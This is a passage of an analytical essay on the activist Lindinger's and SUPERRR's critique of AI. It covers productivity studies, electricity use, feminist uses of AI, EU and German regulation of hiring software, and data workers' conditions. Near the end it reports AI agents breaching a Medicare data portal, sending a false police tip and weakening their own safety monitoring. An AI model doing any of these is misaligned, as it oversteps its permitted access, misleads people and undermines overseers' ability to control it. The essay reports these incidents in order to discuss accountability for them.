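Her claim was too sweeping even then. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents and found that those with an AI assistant solved about 15% more problems per hour. Beginners gained the most, while the best agents gained almost nothing. But a few months after the interview, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a trial that supported her. In it, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, with AI tools allowed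 on about half the tasks, chosen at random. They took 19% longer with the tools. Afterwards they believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

Those programmers had the tools of early 2025. In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which the company had given it access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. It is no longer plausible to deny that there are gains, but it is unclear how far they have spread. In the same month the economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), estimated that building data centres had so far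 raised American GDP by about 0.3%, but he called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". AI companies have unusually skilled users and plenty of work that a computer can check, so they could gain a lot from AI while an insurance office gains little.

The sceptics' best-known figure is that 95% of organisations get no measurable return on generative AI. Lindinger didn't use it in either interview. Anadiotis did, and noted that critics considered the method flawed. The speaker with the newsletter then repeated the figure without that caution in SUPERRR's *AI*, a post on the library sessions, and blamed the missing returns on slop.

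The figure comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report by Project NANDA at the MIT Media Lab. According to PPC Land, the researchers looked at more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed representatives of 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. This is a poor way to estimate a percentage for all companies, though a reasonable way to learn what managers complain about. According to the report, as quoted in Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025), 5% of integrated pilots were "extracting millions in value" and most of the others had no measurable effect on profit and loss. Those others could easily include a pilot that saves each employee an hour a week.

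The report also says that 60% of organisations had evaluated custom or specialised AI systems, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had put one into regular use. By those figures, most of the 95% never ran a pilot, and a quarter of the organisations that ran one went on to use the system regularly.

The report's main explanation is that most of the systems don't retain feedback or adapt to the work around them, and it does not blame slop. Employees often preferred ordinary chatbots. Fortune (2025) reports that workers at more than 90% of the companies used personal accounts for daily tasks, while only 40% of companies had official subscriptions. Law Gazette describes a corporate lawyer who preferred her $20-a-month chatbot to the $50,000 contract-analysis tool her employer had installed. That looks more like bad purchasing than a useless technology. It fits Lindinger's advice about fear of missing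 out, since a company that had asked what its lawyers needed might have saved most of the $50,000.

Anadiotis also cites mixed figures. A McKinsey survey found more companies reporting higher revenue and lower costs from generative AI than in early 2024, while the US Census Bureau recorded a fall in AI use among companies with 250 or more employees, from 14% to 12%, in the months after June 2025. Neither is strong evidence about efficiency. The survey relies on what managers report, and the Census Bureau figures measure use, which is a weak guide because a company can give up a useful tool or keep a useless one.

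### How much electricity?

HackerNoon reports Lindinger's view that the AI industry has a devastating effect on the environment and climate. SUPERRR argues more specifically that large models need a lot of resources and always will. It expects only limited efficiency gains, and it expects "agentic" AI, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf, to cancel them out by sending data to and from data centres all day.

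More recent data weakens the claim about limited efficiency. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, 33 times less than a year earlier. The figure comes from the company selling the service and excludes the energy used for training. Still, an agent that needed a hundred such requests to book a restaurant table, one of SUPERRR's examples, would use less electricity than it takes to boil a full kettle.

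The evidence better supports SUPERRR on total electricity use. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected about 945 terawatt-hours, or roughly 3%, by 2030. Use has kept growing even as each request takes less energy, because people make more requests and companies build larger systems. Whether 3% counts as devastating depends on where the power comes from and what people get for it. The global percentage also doesn't show the effects on a town that is next to a new gas-fired plant or short of water.

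### If the technology works

Several of these claims are about what AI can't do, and they have been the weakest part of the case. Lindinger's argument holds without them. Even if a model translated perfectly, used little electricity and never put back a banned word, the people whose books were used to train it would still not have agreed to that. A handful of companies would still own it and set its price, and they would have more power than before because more people would depend on a model that worked. It would also still make sense to ask what the model is for. Gengler (2026), in a German book on feminist AI, also calls purpose the most important thing.

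Refusing AI tools does, however, mean giving up more as they improve. A small organisation loses nothing by refusing a poor translation tool, but if the tool is excellent, paying a translator instead leaves less money for everything else, perhaps including the people the organisation exists to help. Lindinger could accept that loss, and her first reason suggests she would, but she has mostly argued as if there were no loss to accept.

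Her point that nobody has to accept AI as inevitable is also more useful to some people than to others. "It doesn't have to be there," she told HackerNoon. "You can make the decision." The directors of a non-profit can refuse AI, and so can a freelance translator whose clients now pay only for correcting machine output, but refusing won't bring back the translator's old rates.

### Feminists who use it anyway

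By contrast, Chayn, a non-profit for survivors of abuse whose founder has shared a stage with SUPERRR, chose to use AI. Its Survivor AI writes formal letters asking platforms to take down intimate images shared without consent. Francesca Jarvis of Chayn used to write such letters for survivors and knew how exhausting they were. Her colleagues consulted survivors twice while designing the tool, paid them for their time and offered them therapy sessions afterwards. In One Future Collective's *Navigating the Contradictions* (2025), Jarvis acknowledges that Chayn uses AI knowing that it relies on exploited workers and harms the environment. The host, Vandita Morarka, asks what harm people allow to continue while they look for a perfect solution.

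That is a hard question for SUPERRR, because its staff can wait for a translator, but somebody whose pictures are spreading tonight probably can't wait for a lawyer. The tool assumes that platforms respond better to formal letters and that AI can write them without a lawyer, but Jarvis also said that Chayn had not yet proved either assumption. Even if platforms do respond better to formal letters, a form with blanks for the platform, the link and the relevant law might be enough, without a language model. Lindinger's question, "what for?", is useful here because the answer could favour the AI.

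Catherine D'Ignazio, co-author of *Data Feminism*, is closer to Lindinger. Asked whether feminist generative AI is possible at scale, she said no, with caveats, because of who owns the technology and the emphasis on profit (flotisserie, 2026, *Gender, Power and AI*). She then described a project from her own lab as a reasonable use of AI. It comes from her work with activists who record killings of women and use machine learning to find relevant news reports. That software sorts articles and doesn't write them, so her two answers are consistent, and they show why Lindinger wants people to name the method. Researchers at Delft University of Technology are more hopeful about generative AI and run a Feminist Generative AI Lab, which combines it with feminist methods and design.

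### Is hype the right target?

Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer share most of Lindinger's worries but think that exposing hype is the wrong way to act on them. Calling something hype means saying that it can't do what the seller claims. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, they argue that a tool can fail at its official task and still do what powerful people want from it.

They give the example of "Catch and Revoke", a US State Department programme that uses AI to scan social media and cancel the visas of foreigners over their speech. The programme will certainly flag the wrong people. But if the aim is to make foreigners keep quiet, mistakes help, because nobody can be sure of being safe. It is hard to prove that officials want the errors, and the essay relies partly on their reluctance to correct them. The errors have the same effect on a student deciding whether to post something, whether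 or not officials want them.

Their argument about wages is stronger. An employer only needs AI that is cheap and passable, not as good as a good worker, just as IKEA's furniture didn't have to match a cabinetmaker's. The threat of replacement alone may hold pay down. The claim that AI will take over office work serves as advertising to investors and as a warning to office workers not to ask for a raise.

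The criticism largely doesn't apply to Lindinger, since she asks what hype is for and who gains from it. It applies more to SUPERRR's zine, which lists "AI will take our jobs" among the myths. If Blix and Glimmer are right, telling a worried translator that this is a myth could leave her less prepared for cuts to her fees. However, they also count on AI being weak when they compare it to cheap furniture and say it can't tell truth from bullshit. Better models would give the translator's clients more reason to cut her fees.

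## How does Lindinger want AI regulated, and who should answer for its harms?

In her early 2025 interview with BMZ Digital.Global, Lindinger said that discrimination by AI is "not an ethical problem, but a breach of fundamental rights", and that people should call it that. A company can answer an ethical complaint with a code of conduct or an advisory board, but someone whose rights it has violated can take it to court, where it has to defend itself.

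Lindinger named Germany's General Equal Treatment Act as a law that already applies. The act covers ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual identity, but not poverty. It also allows some practices that put one group at a disadvantage, if the employer has a good enough reason. Software that marks applicants down for living in a poor district may therefore be lawful, unless the district is a stand-in for something like ethnic origin. SUPERRR takes an intersectional approach that includes poverty, so "ethical problem" is still the accurate term for part of what she objects to, unless the law changes.

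Lindinger said regulators should first find out where AI could do the most harm, either because it affects many people or because it affects people who already face discrimination. She called it "a conceivable step" for companies to disclose the data behind their models so that auditors can examine it. Audits should be compulsory wherever discrimination is common, she said, but she didn't say who would do them. Because she doubted that any system would ever be completely free of discrimination, she put great weight on what people can do afterwards. She said they must always be able to object to an automated decision with reasonable effort, or hand the objection to an interest group, since those who face discrimination have less time and money to enforce their rights.

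### A rejected applicant

Suppose an accountant applies for a job after three years at home with a small child. Software scores all 300 applications, and the recruiter reads only the top 20. The employer trained the software on its past hires, few of whom had career gaps, so the accountant scores badly and gets a standard rejection email.

The applicant doesn't know that software was involved. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the employer to tell applicants about fully automated decisions, which it may do somewhere in a privacy notice, and lets her ask what data it holds on her and how it reached its decision. The GDPR also generally forbids fully automated decisions with serious effects. There are exceptions, for example if she explicitly consented, but she could then usually demand that a person review the result. The employer might reply that its recruiter makes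 the decisions, but nobody read her application. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice also held that a score can itself be the automated decision if whoever receives it relies on it heavily.

The right to object that Lindinger wants therefore already exists, but only people who find out they need it can use it. It does little to help them if the reviewer sees the same low score and agrees with it.

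The accountant would seek compensation under the equal treatment act. Women take most such breaks, so penalising the breaks can be indirect sex discrimination. If she can show facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. But all she has is one email, and the useful facts are in the other 299 applicants' scores, which she has no general right to see. In *Gesellschaftliche Risiken von KI-Anwendungen ernst nehmen*, a Left party motion in the Bundestag, Lemke, Bünger and colleagues (2026) say that German anti-discrimination law has a gap for automated decisions. They don't explain the gap, but access to evidence is probably a large part of it.

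Audits and interest groups would help most here. An auditor could score all 300 applications again with the career gaps removed and see who moves up. A women's organisation that heard from 20 rejected accountants could notice a pattern that none of them could see alone. The GDPR already lets non-profits file complaints on behalf of people who ask them to. Under the equal treatment act, anti-discrimination associations can assist a claimant in court, but they generally can't sue in their own name.

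### What the AI Act adds, and when

The AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, sets duties according to the risk and type of a system, and classes hiring software as high-risk. Providers will have to check their training data for bias and keep records that authorities can inspect. Employers will have to tell applicants that they use such software. These requirements are close to Lindinger's list, except that providers of hiring software assess their own compliance, without an outside auditor.

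These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier the EU postponed them through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties for hiring software and other listed uses now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products with their own EU safety rules start on 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by December 2027 are covered only if somebody substantially modifies them later. A private employer that buys scoring software in the autumn of 2027 and leaves it unmodified may never have to tell the accountant about it. If she applies to a city council instead, the council has until August 2030 to comply.

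Companies have an argument for delay. Kilian (2026), writing for the German AI association, which represents more than 650 companies and experts, told the Bundestag that many members have neither a large compliance budget nor their own lawyers, and need clear rules soon. The technical standards that would show companies how to comply were not ready. But the exemption for older systems will still apply once the standards are ready, and the postponement extends it to another sixteen months' worth of products.

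Before the Omnibus, Lindinger had responded to the complaint that regulation holds back innovation. *Innovative Datenpolitik* (Lindinger, 2024), her statement to the Bundestag's digital committee, cites a survey in which 78% of companies named legal uncertainty as their biggest difficulty with the GDPR, ahead of data protection. The finding is a good reply to people who blame data protection, though it also supports Kilian's request for clarity. Lindinger gave Germany's coronavirus warning app as an example of innovation under strict rules, because its developers kept the data decentralised and used pseudonyms. She also wrote that nobody may weigh fundamental rights against economic interests. The law is less absolute, because the GDPR's preamble calls for balancing data protection against other fundamental rights, which under EU law include the freedom to run a business.

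Her statement makes the more original point that equal-treatment law helps after somebody has discriminated, whereas data protection can stop an employer from collecting the information in the first place. This works well for a photograph or a date of birth, but less well for the accountant, because a career gap can act as a proxy for her sex even if the employer never asks for it. As with the welfare office's scores, an auditor also needs the missing information to check for bias. The Omnibus deals with part of this problem by letting more companies process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or disability, to find and correct bias, under strict safeguards. But Orrick points out that the change doesn't oblige anyone to look for bias, so until the high-risk duties start, a company that doesn't want to find it can often avoid checking.

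Germany's law implementing the AI Act came into force on 29 July 2026. The federal network regulator, Bundesnetzagentur (2026), announced that it was now the central point for complaints and would supervise sensitive uses, including certain AI systems for managing workers. The accountant can write to it now, but until December 2027 it will have few duties to enforce in her case. The Bundestag made late changes meant to help people find the right authority and complain more easily, which fits Lindinger's demand for "reasonable effort".

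Lindinger's first step, finding out where AI does harm, requires a list of where it is used. Sombetzki (2026), a policy specialist at AlgorithmWatch, asked the Bundestag for a compulsory register of AI in public authorities, because the EU's planned database of high-risk systems will hold only limited information. Lemke and colleagues also want a register. They say that the federal government had rated the risk of its own systems as low or minimal, or hadn't rated it at all, and that some of these ratings were wrong. As members of an opposition party, they have an interest in saying so, but a public register would let other people check.

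Lindinger seems to have said little about the AI Act, and none of the ten posts on SUPERRR Lab's front page in May 2026 was about it. The Left's motion is closer to a full programme. In it, the party opposed the Omnibus, arguing that nobody can postpone the dangers of systems already in use, and proposed excluding AI altogether from areas where the risk of discrimination is especially high. This goes further than Lindinger's proposals and shouldn't be attributed to her. In parliament, SUPERRR has concentrated on the people who prepare the data.

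### The people who prepare the data

In the ministry interview, Lindinger said that critics and regulators look mainly at what AI does to society and should also look at how companies make it. She described data work, the labelling, sorting and moderating that AI systems depend on, as precarious and sometimes traumatic. Companies often send this work to poorer countries and keep the profits in rich ones. The AI Act mentions labelling as a factor in data quality, but it doesn't regulate labellers' pay or the work's effects on their health.

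Joan Kinyua, who chairs Kenya's Data Labelers Association, told a Bundestag hearing in April 2026 about her eight years in the industry. *Arbeitsbedingungen und psychischer Gesundheitsschutz von Datenarbeiterinnen und Datenarbeitern* (Zerr, Meiser et al., 2026) summarises her evidence. She earned about $250 a month, often without a contract or health insurance, and worked many hours unpaid. Nobody told her what the work was for. She labelled images for self-driving cars, but also had to look at confidential documents, surveillance footage and scenes of violence, and she developed panic attacks.

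Other evidence suggests her experience is not unusual. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), a study with a union of content moderators, found moderation work in 43 of 55 African countries, for 17 major firms. Workers reported insecure jobs and too little psychological support. Only 81 people answered the questionnaire, and a union is more likely to reach workers with complaints. Fairwork (2025), which rates working conditions, reports that the data firm Sama scored no points in its first assessment in 2023, even though Sama had invited the assessors in. The total number of data workers is much less certain. Zerr and colleagues quote a World Bank range of 150 to 430 million, but it covers online gig work in general, including logo design.

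Kloiber, more than Lindinger, has publicly represented SUPERRR's work with content moderators. In March 2023 SUPERRR, the union ver.di and two other groups brought about 50 moderators together in Berlin. Foxglove's *Social media content moderators in Germany launch manifesto for change* (2023) reports that more than 300 moderators signed the resulting manifesto. Cengiz Haksöz, a moderator, gave evidence to the Bundestag alongside Kloiber that June. His employer, Telus International, suspended him after he spoke out. SUPERRR, ver.di and Foxglove started a petition in his support, and CrimScapes' *Content Moderator in Germany Talks Back and Gets Sent on Leave* urged readers to sign it.

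In August 2024 SUPERRR, the Kenyan group Siasa Place and Germany's development agency GIZ held a meeting in Nairobi, where data workers from both countries agreed on eight demands. SUPERRR's *Data workers demand safe and fair conditions* lists them all. The workers want tech companies to employ moderators directly, pay for overtime and equipment, apply the same standards everywhere and let workers organise. They also want access to an independent clinician at any hour for workers who see disturbing material, and an end to the non-disclosure agreements that stop workers from talking about their jobs. Kloiber told the 2026 hearing that many workers can't even prove to another employer what work they have done.

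Some of these demands would cost companies very little, such as ending the secrecy about working conditions while still requiring workers to protect users' private data. Applying the same standards everywhere would cost far more, and companies that use Kenyan workers because their wages are low might hire fewer of them. Safe work may be worth the loss of some jobs, but the harm would fall on the workers who lost their income.

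Direct employment gave TikTok's Berlin moderators some protection, but it did not save their jobs. They had a works council, and when TikTok announced in 2025 that it would lay off about 150 of them, they held what Zerr and colleagues call the first strike at a social media platform in Germany. TikTok reached an agreement with ver.di but still gave the moderators' work to outside contractors and to AI that they had helped to train. In *Data Work*, SUPERRR's review of its year, Melake thinks the jobs are more likely to go to cheaper workers than to software. The Berlin moderators could at least strike and bargain, which is much harder for a freelancer in Nairobi whose account a platform can close overnight.

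The project has produced some practical results. Kinyua's association announced its launch at a roundtable that SUPERRR helped to organise in January 2025. Data Workers' Inquiry, a research project in which data workers study their own conditions, describes a joint fundraiser with SUPERRR after a group of former Sama workers lost their jobs and were stranded in Nairobi. The fundraiser helped eleven women get home. Changing the law is slower. In *Care Work and Endurance. Lessons from Feminist Activism in Platform Work*, Kloiber puts some hope in supply-chain laws, which make large companies check for abuses at their suppliers, but in July 2026 Zerr and colleagues were still asking the government how far such laws cover digital services. The Left's motion would settle that question by making AI providers liable for labellers' pay and conditions. Kinyua also holds German carmakers responsible,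 according to netzpolitik.org's page *Data Labelers Association*, and she doesn't count on unions to solve the problem.

Lindinger also objects that companies train models on "data from entire societies" when it is often unclear whether they are allowed to. EU copyright law generally lets companies copy material they can lawfully access for automated analysis, unless the owner has opted out, and courts are still working out how this applies to generative AI. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training material. An illustrator could learn from such a summary that a company had used a certain large website, but probably not whether it had used her drawings. The Left would require permission and payment before training. This would help copyright owners, but do little for someone whose forum posts or medical questions are in the data.

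### Who answers for an agent?

Technology "does not act on its own, nor is it a force of nature", Lindinger said in the same interview. She was talking about disinformation, but she drew the same lesson for biased software. She argued that people should stop humanising AI, find those who benefit from it and hold them accountable. By that reasoning, if a recruiter tells the accountant that "the system" rejected her, the employer is still responsible, because it bought the system and decided to read only 20 applications.

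As a description of AI agents, though, the sentence is out of date, because agents that people set to work have done things nobody intended. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In July Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). In October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. The company had no satisfying explanation, ABC News reports in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

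Lindinger can drop the claim and still reach the same conclusion. Under German civil law, someone who keeps a dog as a pet has to pay if it bites a visitor, even if it had never bitten anyone before. The owner is liable precisely because dogs do things their owners didn't want. A company that deploys an agent it can't fully predict is in a similar position, except that it also built the agent and earns money from it.

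Her claim that people use technology for a purpose could even make it too easy for companies to blame their users. The AI Act's new ban on AI-made intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, in force since 2 December 2026, rules out this excuse. According to Orrick, it covers tools designed to make such images, and other systems if such images are reasonably foreseeable and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. New EU product liability rules, for products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and make its manufacturer liable for defects that cause injury, property damage or data loss. The rules don't cover discrimination alone, so they won't help the accountant.

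A safety researcher would reply that liability is not enough. It gives OpenAI a reason to prevent the next incident, but someone still has to run experiments to find out why an agent treated an ordinary instruction as permission to weaken the monitoring. The company might also be unable to pay for a large enough disaster. Lindinger could agree with all of this and add, as some safety researchers would, that a company could keep its agent off the market until it can explain what the agent did.

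She is warier of how people talk about the subject. When they use "AI" as a catch-all, she told HackerNoon, they imagine an all-powerful machine and the conversation becomes "Terminator all the way down". That is a fair complaint about many panel discussions, but research on the 2026 incidents is as specific as she asks, because those incidents involved particular products on particular websites. Her disagreement with many safety researchers is about priorities. They would study a false tip that police marked as spam because a more capable agent might do something much worse. Lindinger would probably rather spend the time on people like the accountant and Kinyua, whom AI companies and their customers are already harming.

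Both camps want outsiders to examine what companies do. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, as it explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic could end this voluntary arrangement, so safety researchers have good reason to prefer the compulsory audits Lindinger wants. The EU has moved some way towards compulsory audits. The Omnibus put the European Commission's AI Office in charge of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and clarified the office's powers to inspect them. These systems should include many of OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents.

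The two kinds of audit need different people and different evidence. Someone testing whether an agent will get around a restriction can use a simulated computer network, while a bias auditor needs to know which job applicants are women. Neither would normally find out what a labeller in Nairobi earns, but an inspector with legal powers could ask for the contracts.
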